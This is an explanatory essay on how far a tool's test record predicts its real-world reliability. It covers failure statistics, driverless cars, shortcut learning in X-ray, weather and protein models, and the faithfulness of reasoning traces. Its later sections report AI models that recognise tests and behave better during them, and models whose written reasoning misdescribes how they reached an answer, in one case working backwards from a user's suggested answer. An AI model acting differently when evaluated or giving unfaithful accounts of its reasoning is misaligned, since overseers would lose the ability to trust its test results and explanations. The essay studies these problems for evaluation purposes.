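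Extremely reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned this by operating very many switches, and no feasible amount of testing could have shown it beforehand. To be confident before use, engineers need other evidence, such as that the design is simple or differs only slightly from one that has already worked well. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence was strong enough for complex software. For example, if a company's method has produced a good enough program *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes.

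### Driverless cars

Cars are a good test of these ideas because people drive many miles and the authorities count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove they are safe. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

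A record without failures is the easiest case. If self-driving cars' true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. For a 5% improvement, they would need 215 billion. More common events require far less driving, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before release and need other methods, such as simulation.

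By June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in several American cities. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with an injury, while Waymo's cars had about 183, or 82% fewer. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, while Waymo's cars had 3, or 95% fewer. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

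These are the company's own figures, but outside researchers have reached similar results on a smaller record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Rise of the machines* explains that its researchers read the descriptions of Waymo's incidents and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, with 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

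The rule of three is useful for reading the results of single cities. Waymo reports no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of its cities, but the strength of this evidence varies a good deal:

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
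| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the clean record is enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers. The record in Austin is barely enough to show this, and the record in Atlanta is not enough, because human drivers there would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance and could easily have had none.

The evidence on deaths alone is still limited. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, so it doesn't report a separate comparison. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it isn't the right comparison for taxis on city streets. Cars with 95% fewer serious crashes will probably also kill fewer people,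 but this is an inference from serious crashes to fatal ones.

Waymo has also changed its software many times while building up this record. It pools the miles from different releases because each release has too few on its own. The total shows how the service has performed on average, but not whether next month's release is safe. Waymo relies on separate tests and safety reviews for that.

### Tasks with many steps

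A small failure rate can become a large one when a task has many steps. If a tool gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole task, it will complete a task of 100 steps with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To complete such tasks 95% of the time, it would have to get about 99.95% of the steps right. Flight software is an extreme case. A program that handles ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, and Butler and Finelli calculate that, to meet the requirement for the whole flight, it could fail on at most about three inputs in a thousand trillion.

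This calculation can be too pessimistic for AI agents, because an agent may notice and correct its mistakes. If it corrects nine out of ten, the chance of finishing the task rises from 37% to about 90%. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the steps, but real tools often make most of their mistakes on a few kinds of problem.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows this clustering. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. On the strictest score, which counts a task only if all sixteen answers are right, they averaged 86%. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The models scored higher because their errors were clustered. When a model failed to get all sixteen right, it got three or four wrong on average.

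A single correct answer is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the average, because a model that fails a task on a fifth of its tries will usually pass the first time. Rabanser and colleagues, who measured the consistency of AI agents in early 2026, found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. A developer who reports one run of each test would miss much of this inconsistency.

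People can also overestimate the risk of a long task when they estimate it from its parts. Suppose a process has ten steps and each step has passed 1,000 independent trials. The rule of three gives each step a bound of 0.3%, and adding these up suggests that the whole process might fail 3% of the time. But it is very unlikely that all ten steps have failure rates near their upper bounds and that none failed in testing. A joint calculation gives a 95% bound of only 0.3% for the whole process. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because combining several bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%.

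### Rare failures that cost a lot

Average accuracy counts every error equally, but people care about how much harm each error does. A tool's expected loss is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by the harm it does, summed over all kinds.

Suppose the office can choose between two programs for paying its invoices. On 10,000 invoices, Program A makes 100 mistakes, which cost $20 each to fix, or $2,000 in total. Program B makes only ten mistakes on the same number of invoices. Nine of them cost $20 each, but in the tenth it pays $50,000 to a fraudster, so its mistakes cost $50,180 in total, about 25 times as much as Program A's.

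The office probably wouldn't discover this in a trial. If it tests program B on 1,000 invoices, there is about a 90% chance that the expensive mistake won't occur. The office will see about one cheap mistake, compared with about ten from program A, so program B will look like the obvious choice.

Assuming the worst failure rate that the trial allows can greatly overstate the risk. By the rule of three, program B could make the expensive mistake on up to 0.3% of invoices, for an expected loss of $150 per invoice, but the true figure is about $5. Program A would get the same estimate if it too had made no expensive mistakes in 1,000 trials, even if its design made them impossible. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire when people use the upper bound in further calculations or decisions. It advises that it is "better to be candid than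 conservative", which means using everything one knows about how likely the failure is and considering the whole range of plausible rates instead of the worst one.

This is good advice when there is evidence from similar programs. If they had handled a million invoices and paid five fraudsters, the office could start from a rate of five in a million, and 1,000 trials without a failure would hardly change that estimate. But the office would then be assuming that the new program is similar enough to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing way to measure similarity for software. An unusual new AI model may not be similar enough to any earlier program.

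### Predicting failures nobody has seen

AI developers can learn more from a test than someone who can only count failures. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to produce a particular harmful answer even if it never does so in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this to estimate the probability of a harmful output for each of a limited number of requests. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added requests, and extrapolated. They could forecast behaviour over up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

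A thousandfold gain is large for a developer who can test a few thousand requests and expects millions. But the method assumes that users' requests resemble those in the test, and that the pattern in the highest probabilities continues beyond the tested range. Butler and Finelli raised a similar problem with models of software failure. We can check such a model only where failures are common enough to observe, so its success there doesn't guarantee that it works where they are extremely rare. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts against larger sets of requests, which the flight engineers could not do, but each further extrapolation needs a new check. Someone also has to specify the harmful behaviour beforehand, so the method doesn't help with failures nobody has thought of.

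### How many failures are acceptable?

Most tools don't have to meet the standards of flight software. If an office can accept mistakes on 5% of its invoices, about 60 trials without a mistake give it 95% confidence that a program meets that standard. People who say that good results are enough are often thinking of uses like this, where a modest record does justify relying on the tool, provided that the trials resemble the tool's ordinary work.

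The people a tool replaces also make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini, who were strict about aircraft, accepted that a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce risk because human surgery is quite prone to failure. Waiting for proof that driverless cars are safe can also lead to deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considers the possibility that cars released before they are as safe as an average driver would improve faster, and so save more lives overall. It also mentions that an early crash could turn the public against the whole industry.

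Comparing a tool with people is fairer than comparing it with perfection, but we still have to choose which people. Waymo's benchmark includes all human drivers in the area, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for a city that wants to know how driverless taxis affect its roads. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and one with a sober professional driver needs a different figure, and Waymo says there are no public data to calculate it from.

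People's faults also vary from person to person, but every copy of a tool has the same ones. A fleet of human drivers and a fleet of driverless cars running the same software could have the same average crash rate, but an unusual road layout might confuse a few of the drivers and every one of the cars. A crash record collected before such a road was built would not show this difference.

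## Why a tool can fail when conditions change

A strange road layout can cause errors in every copy of the same driving software because all the copies use the same cues. A cue that works well in one place may be missing or mean something different in another. People can't detect this problem from a tool's record if the tool has only been used where the cue works well.

### Two classifiers with the same score

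Suppose hospital A tests two programs that decide from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. Each gets 950 out of 1,000 X-rays right. The first has learned to recognize the cloudy patches that pneumonia causes in the lungs. The second has learned to look for a small mark that the hospital's portable scanner leaves in the corner of the picture. Staff use this scanner for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. At hospital A, nearly all of these patients have pneumonia and few of the others do, so a program that answers "pneumonia" whenever it finds the mark is right 95% of the time.

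Hospital B buys both programs because of these results. Its staff use the portable scanner for any patient when the main one is busy, so the mark matches the diagnosis only 50% of the time. Pneumonia looks the same in both hospitals, so the first program is still right 95% of the time, but the second is now right only 50% of the time.

More testing at hospital A would not have helped. A hundred thousand X-rays would only have shown more precisely that both programs are right about 95% of the time there.

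The mark is a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the tested cases but isn't what makes it right. Hospital A's results contain evidence of this in the 50 X-rays where the mark and the diagnosis disagree. The second program is wrong on all 50, while the first should be right on 47 or 48 if its mistakes are unrelated to the mark. But someone would have to sort the results by the mark to see this, and nobody is likely to do that without already suspecting the shortcut. If the mark had always matched the diagnosis, there would have been no mismatched X-rays to check.

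It may seem odd that training would produce the second program when the lungs are there to be read. But a shortcut can improve the score of a program that also reads the lungs. Suppose the lungs are clear enough to read on 90% of X-rays and tell a program nothing on the other 10%. A program that looks only at the lungs gets all of the clear ones right and half of the rest, or 95% in total. A third program that reads the lungs when it can, and otherwise goes by the mark, scores

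0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 99.5%

at hospital A. A training procedure that rewards right answers will favour this third program, and so will a hospital that compares scores. At hospital B it scores 95%, the same as the program that reads only the lungs. In a hospital where the mark matched the diagnosis only 20% of the time, it would score 92%. Most real shortcuts are probably more like this than like the second program, and the loss is small enough that people could put it down to chance.

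*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tests real classifiers for such failures. The researchers took 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, trained neural networks on those from one or two systems, and tested the networks on those from the others. In three out of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from the new hospitals. A network could also tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Knowing the system helped to predict pneumonia, because about a third of the X-rays from one system showed it, compared with about 1% from another. When the researchers pooled these two systems, sorting the X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861, where guessing would give 0.5. A network trained on the pooled X-rays scored 0.931 on new ones from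 the same two systems and 0.815 on those from the third.

The hospitals differed in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the shortcut. But Zech and colleagues also artificially varied the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. As this difference grew, the networks did better on the pooled X-rays but not on the outside ones, as we would expect if they were using the hospital as a cue.

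Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a large enough test gives a good estimate of how even an opaque model will do, provided the cases in use follow the same probability distribution as those in the test. The cases at hospital B follow a different distribution. Huang and Grote mention two remedies that some researchers think are more efficient than trying to explain a model's outputs. Developers can clean the data beforehand, or have software flag cases that look unlike the training data.

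Once somebody knew about the mark, hospital A could crop that corner off every X-ray. A warning system might not help, because hospital B's X-rays may look like hospital A's, with similar lungs and the same mark on about as many of them. Only the relation between the mark and the disease has changed, and nobody can see that from a single X-ray.

### Many models, one score

The training data at hospital A don't determine which of these programs the hospital ends up with. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification. The same data and training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on an ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained the same kind of network several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training.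 The resulting networks had almost the same test scores but differed much more when conditions changed, for example when networks for diagnosing eye disease were given photographs from a type of camera that was not in their training data.

This is why Duede warned that a scientist who looks only at the scores can't tell which model she has. A random number alone may determine which model she gets, so one copy's success at a new hospital is limited evidence about the next copy, even if the developer made no deliberate changes.

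Underspecification isn't peculiar to neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a standard model of epidemics, whose equations anyone can read. Let β be the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and let *D* be the number of days for which that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a daily rate of about

β − 1 ÷ *D*.

Cases at first grow by 10% a day both when β is 0.3 and *D* is 5 and when β is 0.15 and *D* is 20, so the first few weeks of case numbers fit both versions equally well. But if nothing is done to stop the disease, about 58% of the population will eventually catch it in the first version and about 94% in the second. More precise counts from those early weeks would hardly help to tell which version is right, but a doctor who knew how long patients stay infectious could tell at once.

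Developers can similarly stress-test trained models by running them on deliberately altered cases and keeping only the models that pass. At hospital A, they could add the mark to some X-rays and erase it from others. Only the second program would change its answers. Stress tests work very well for changes that somebody has thought of.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is a good place to look for these failures in tools that people use, because the weather keeps breaking records and there are two very different kinds of tool to compare. Conventional forecasts come from computers that solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI forecasting models learn from several decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. They are much faster and, on average, often more accurate. But they have had no examples of temperatures above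 the existing record, whereas the equations don't change at that point.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such a boundary on purpose in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, and a second on the same data without any period that had a tropical storm of about Category 3 or stronger, on a scale that goes up to 5. For comparison, they trained a third version with the same amount of data removed at random but all the strong storms left in. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023.

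All the versions were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather and weaker storms, but they differed on Category 5 storms. The pressure at the centre of a storm falls as it gets stronger, and in these data a Category 5 storm reaches about 970 hectopascals or less. The versions that had seen strong storms forecast most, but not all, of this drop. The version that had not seen them barely got below 980, and nothing in its output indicated that anything was wrong. If a storm was already stronger than any in its training data when the forecast began, this version forecast that the storm would weaken. In September 2023, the winds of Hurricane Lee increased by 85 miles an hour in a single day, but every forecast by this version had the storm weakening at first.

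This resembles the case of the two X-ray programs. Anyone comparing the models on ordinary weather would have found no reason to prefer one, because the difference would have appeared only in the most damaging storms. The random removal also rules out a mere shortage of data as the explanation.

Sun and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they removed strong storms from the training data only for the western Pacific. This version of the model still forecast that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and for three of them it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Strong storms from other tropical regions helped in a way that storms outside the tropics did not. Many storms outside the tropics have equally low pressure, but they didn't help because different physical processes drive them. So the model could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one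 region to another, but it apparently couldn't extend what it had learned from weaker storms to stronger ones.

### Record-breaking heat

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) used real records instead of artificial gaps to compare three leading AI models with HRES, the most detailed physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The researchers found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, then looked for later weather that broke those records. In 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with each small area and time counted separately.

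Most of the AI models beat HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the old record was exceeded, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft cap on temperature. The models also tended to go wrong on the same events. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

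Two groups of researchers disputed this conclusion in October 2026. Their main objection is statistical. Suppose that on days like tomorrow the temperature reaches 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees, each equally often, and that the local record is 41. A model trained to minimize its squared error should forecast the average, 39. On days that break the record, this forecast is three degrees too low. Someone who looked only at those days would conclude that the model can't foresee records, although no other single number would give a smaller squared error over all the days. The AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study were trained in roughly this way. HRES instead computes one possible course of the weather, so it sometimes forecasts 42.

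Zhang and colleagues foresaw part of the problem and ran a second comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the weather, exceeded the record. HRES still did better. This result addresses the objection to looking only at record days, but not the one to comparing an average with a single possible outcome.

A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that differ slightly from each other. If a quarter of them reach a record 42 degrees, the forecast chance of a record is 25%. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on the heat of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For the AI ensembles, the figures were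 9–17% and 11–21%. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so much of the problem was easy to fix. Even after the correction, the AI ensembles were clearly better on scores that also penalize false alarms.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles and got a similar result for heat and cold. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles' error scores for heat were 18–34% lower than the physics-based ensemble's at the old record, and 55–62% lower well beyond it. The results for wind were less one-sided. Three of the AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one at the old record, but the fourth, a small model, did worse throughout.

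There are good reasons to be cautious about the largest of these figures. Only 28 cases of heat went that far beyond the old record, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases alone, one of the best AI ensembles did about 18% worse than the physics-based one by another measure.

The result also depends on what counts as the true temperature. Thermometers don't cover the whole globe, so researchers compare forecasts with reconstructions of past weather, which differ. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single forecasts for 2020, the AI models did better than HRES on temperature records according to one reconstruction and worse according to another. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on record cases whichever reconstruction they used. The two October studies also differ on how the physics-based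 ensemble errs. Wessel and colleagues found that it gave records too low a probability, while Van Velthoven and colleagues, using a different reconstruction, found that it forecast extreme heat records about eight times too often. Wessel and colleagues confirmed their results against weather station data.

On the whole, the newer evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that AI models can't forecast heat beyond the local record. The Geneva and Karlsruhe researchers who made the original comparison are now testing ensembles too, according to Physics World. But a temperature that breaks one town's record may not be new to a model trained on the whole world's weather, because it may be ordinary in another town with a similar climate. This fits what Sun and colleagues found when they removed one ocean's storms from the training data. Their harder test, in which the model had seen no strong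 tropical storms anywhere, is closer to what people fear from unprecedented weather. They ran it on only one model because training is expensive, and that model predates the ensembles.

In recent tests on real storms, AI models forecast some features of extreme weather better than others. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI ensemble predicted a storm's position more accurately than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 tropical storms in 2025. But it underestimated the strongest winds, which the physics-based ensemble predicted more accurately. A storm's path depends largely on the winds around it, which are not rare, so a model can learn about them from ordinary weather. It can learn less that way about the winds near the storm's centre. Failure to extrapolate may not fully explain the underestimates, though, because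 the reconstruction of past weather from which the AI models learned also makes the strongest winds too weak.

### Drugs and altered proteins

AlphaFold 3 predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including possible drugs. A drug usually works by sitting in a pocket of a protein, held there by forces between its atoms and the protein's. Researchers commonly count a prediction as right if it places the molecule within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of its measured position. On one well-known benchmark, AlphaFold 3 was right about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

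Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether predictions from AlphaFold 3 and three similar models reflect these forces. They started with a protein that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed all eleven of the protein's building blocks that touch the ATP, in three different ways, and ran the models on each altered protein. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how likely the ATP was to stay in the pocket.

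| Pocket | Simulated chance that ATP stays | What the four AI models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% | All four put ATP in its known position |
| Contacts replaced by the smallest building block | 42% | All four kept ATP in much the same position |
| Contacts replaced by bulky, oily ones | 0% | Two kept ATP wholly in the pocket, two moved it partly |
| Contacts replaced by ones with unlike properties | 0% | ATP stayed in the original pocket |

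The first change is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated ATP often stayed in the pocket too. The other two are hard to dismiss. Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. Masters and colleagues then made the same three kinds of change to 285 proteins with bound molecules. In more than half of the cases it had originally got right, AlphaFold 3 still placed the molecule in the same position.

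They suggest this is because the models use both the protein's sequence and related proteins that a search finds in databases. Changing eleven building blocks in a long protein hardly affects the search, so the models receive much the same information as before. Using related proteins is very helpful for natural proteins, because relatives usually have similar shapes, but it is a shortcut that can fail when someone has changed the protein on purpose.

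The predicted overall shape of a protein can be just as insensitive to changes. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) gave AlphaFold 3 altered versions of 200 proteins, with the changes chosen to be as disruptive as possible. With 40% of the building blocks changed, it still predicted the same general shape, on average, for proteins made of a single chain. Nobody has measured the altered proteins, and a few might really keep their shape. But Feldman and colleagues also tried 15 proteins known from experiments to switch shape when particular parts change, and AlphaFold 3 mostly failed to predict the switch. Its confidence scores gave little warning, because with 20% of the building blocks changed, they still averaged just above the level that users commonly treat as high confidence.

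Most users will never give AlphaFold 3 a deliberately damaged protein, so its performance on real complexes unlike those in its training data matters more to them. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, first released in 2025, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on 2,600 complexes made public after the models' training data had been fixed. They scored each complex from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the closest one in the training data. All four models got steadily worse as similarity fell.

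The less familiar complexes were not physically harder to predict. When the researchers gave a conventional physics-based program the correct shape of the protein, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. They also tried copying the molecule's position from the most similar complex in the training data. On familiar complexes, this crude method came quite close to AlphaFold 3 when judged by the molecule's position alone.

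The 81% comes from a benchmark in which 87% of the complexes scored above 50 for resemblance to the training data, according to Škrinjar and colleagues. The benchmark is therefore a fair guide for a chemist whose molecules resemble known ones, but a poor guide for someone looking for an entirely new kind of drug. In the least familiar group, AlphaFold 3 was right only 23.3% of the time, according to the trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International. The magazine also reports that a newer system from the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, released in February 2026, got 50% of this group right. So the weakness isn't a fixed limit of AI models, though the newer system still fails on half of these cases.

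*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, October 2026) gives more reason for optimism. It compared predictions with previously unpublished structures of hundreds of new molecules bound to a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19. On the 489 structures that were clear enough to use, AlphaFold 3 was right about 70% of the time, compared with 40% for a conventional physics-based program. AlphaFold 3's accuracy did not noticeably depend on how closely a molecule resembled those in its training data.

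The two studies varied different things, so this result need not contradict Škrinjar and colleagues. The molecules in the second study were new, but they all bind to the same pocket of the same protein, and as many as 326 earlier structures from the same project were already public. AlphaFold 3 did badly where the pocket itself did something unusual. In 20 cases a loop of the protein swung open to make room for the molecule, and AlphaFold 3 missed this movement every time. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that such models learn patterns of contact more than physics. Those patterns may be enough for a chemist improving a drug against a well-studied protein.

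Škrinjar and colleagues think AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins unlike those with known structures, because it could draw on billions of protein sequences, although it did worse on proteins without known relatives. Beisbart's inference from AlphaFold 2's record to its next prediction is therefore a good one if the next protein is natural and has many relatives. The record is much weaker evidence of how a new drug will bind or what an engineered protein will look like.

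### When a good record carries over

Despite examples like these, performance in familiar conditions does help predict performance in new ones for many tools. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test for image classifiers, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers that did best on the old test generally did best on the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern for many models and many kinds of change, including satellite pictures from later years and wildlife photographs from new locations. When they plotted accuracy in the new conditions against accuracy in the old, on suitable scales, the models often lay close to a straight line.

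A pattern like this helps someone choose between tools, because the one with the better record will probably also be the better one in new conditions. But it doesn't show how well that tool will perform there. To find out where the line runs, someone has to test at least a few models in those conditions.

The line also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found no such clear pattern for tissue slides from a new hospital, where models with similar scores at the old hospitals could score very differently. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real data on which some models that did better in familiar conditions did worse in new ones. They argued that earlier studies had missed this because they compared too narrow a selection of models. The same reversal happens with our X-ray programs in the hospital where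 the mark matches the diagnosis only 20% of the time. The program that scored 99.5% at hospital A does worse there than the one that scored 95%. The ranking should mostly hold if a change only makes the cases harder, but it can reverse if the change makes a useful cue misleading.

Wider training data often help, to the extent that they weaken the link between a shortcut and the answer. If developers had trained the X-ray programs on equal numbers of pictures from hospitals A and B, a program that used only the mark would have been right just 72.5% of the time, and training would have favoured one that reads the lungs. But the program that falls back on the mark when the lungs are unclear would still have been the most accurate, at about 97%. And when Zech and colleagues pooled data from two hospital systems, they gave their networks a new shortcut, the hospital an X-ray came from.

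The protein models show the same pattern, doing better on molecules that appear in the training data in many different pockets. But when the makers of the Boltz model added nearly two more years of structures to its training data, more than 25,000 in all, Škrinjar and colleagues found no clear improvement on unfamiliar complexes. The new data mainly reduced the number of unfamiliar complexes, which benefits users but won't help them with the ones that remain.

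Tools built on theory have limits as well. The physics-based ensemble predicted too low a temperature for around 40% of the heat records of 2022, although nothing in its equations changes at the old record. In the schoolbook formula for a pendulum, the time of a swing doesn't depend on its width. This is nearly right for small swings, but a pendulum released from the horizontal takes 18% longer than the formula predicts. The formula's derivation assumes small swings, so a user can see where to stop trusting it. This is harder to see for the weather ensemble, because it combines its equations with many approximations for processes too small or complicated to compute.

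### Tools that can tell a test from real use

In the cases so far, conditions changed by accident. A more awkward case is a tool that behaves differently in tests than in use because it can detect when it is being tested.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software ran the emissions controls fully only during emissions tests. In the official American test, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while the steering wheel hardly moves. The software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. On the road it turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which made the matter public in September 2015.

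The cars' test results accurately described how they behaved in tests, and repeating the test or testing more cars would have produced the same results. Such a tool has one failure rate in tests and another in use, and a clean test record puts an upper bound only on the first. With the X-ray programs, an auditor could at least hope to find the problem by testing in enough different hospitals. That doesn't work if the tool can recognize every visit as a test.

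Developers and outside researchers have found that current AI models sometimes recognize when they are being tested, and that some of them behave better when they do. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, the developers may not have intended this, but their test results likewise overstate how well those models behave in ordinary use.

A test that their software did not recognize exposed the cars. Researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the back of two Volkswagens and drove them on ordinary roads. They found that one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The European Union has since made road tests part of the approval of new types of car. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to check a random sample of its ordinary work afterward, so that there is no test for it to recognize while it works.

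## Whether reasoning models are right for the reasons they give

Checking a sample of a model's ordinary work shows whether its answers were right, but not how the model reached them. Reasoning models seem to show this too, because they write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. If the trace accurately describes how the model got its answer, a reader can spot a shortcut before conditions change. But an inaccurate trace that is convincing may lead people to trust the model too much.

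### How a model produces its trace

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It chooses each token by running a calculation with a fixed number of stages on all the text so far. Then it adds the token to the text and runs the calculation again. Each calculation can build on intermediate results in the text, so a model that writes a long trace can work through many more steps than one that answers immediately.

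In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and maths problems when prompted to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to do this without being told. The model writes out its steps, called a trace, and an answer for each of many problems. Software checks the answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make text that led to right answers more likely. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training typically doesn't assess the trace itself, so a faulty trace that ends in the right answer earns the same reward as a sound one. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages faithful traces.

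Most users of the leading models never see the trace. OpenAI has not published its models' raw traces since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. At best, users get a summary, which may leave something out.

Whether an answer is right is a separate question from whether the trace faithfully explains how the model reached it. A model can reach a wrong answer by a bad method that its trace describes faithfully, or give a right answer after an unfaithful trace. Even a trace that makes a sound argument for the answer is unfaithful if the model reached the answer in some other way.

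### Adding 36 and 59

For example, researchers traced which internal components of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, were active when it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together the two paths gave 95. This can be a good method, because if the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only one of them ends in 5.

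When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method also gives 95, but the researchers saw no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found another unusual method in three mid-sized models, which represent numbers as points on a kind of helix and add by manipulating those points.

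The model's explanation is harmless if we only want the sum, but it can mislead us if we use it to predict mistakes. Someone who believed it would expect errors when the model fails to carry, but its actual method goes wrong when the estimate is too rough.

Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't a reasoning model, and it gave this explanation after its answer, but the researchers also looked at steps it wrote before answering. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it sometimes guessed. In one version, the user said that the final answer should be 4, and the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model worked backwards from 4, wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and then multiplied by 5 to get 4, so its steps appeared to confirm the user's answer. When the researchers changed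 the suggested answer, the calculation changed to match it, whereas suggestions about the square root didn't affect the final result. So the faithfulness of a single model's written steps can vary from question to question.

### Hints that traces leave out

Researchers can test for unfaithful traces without looking inside a model by adding something to the prompt that changes its answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and again with each of six kinds of hint, such as an answer that the user seemed to favour. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

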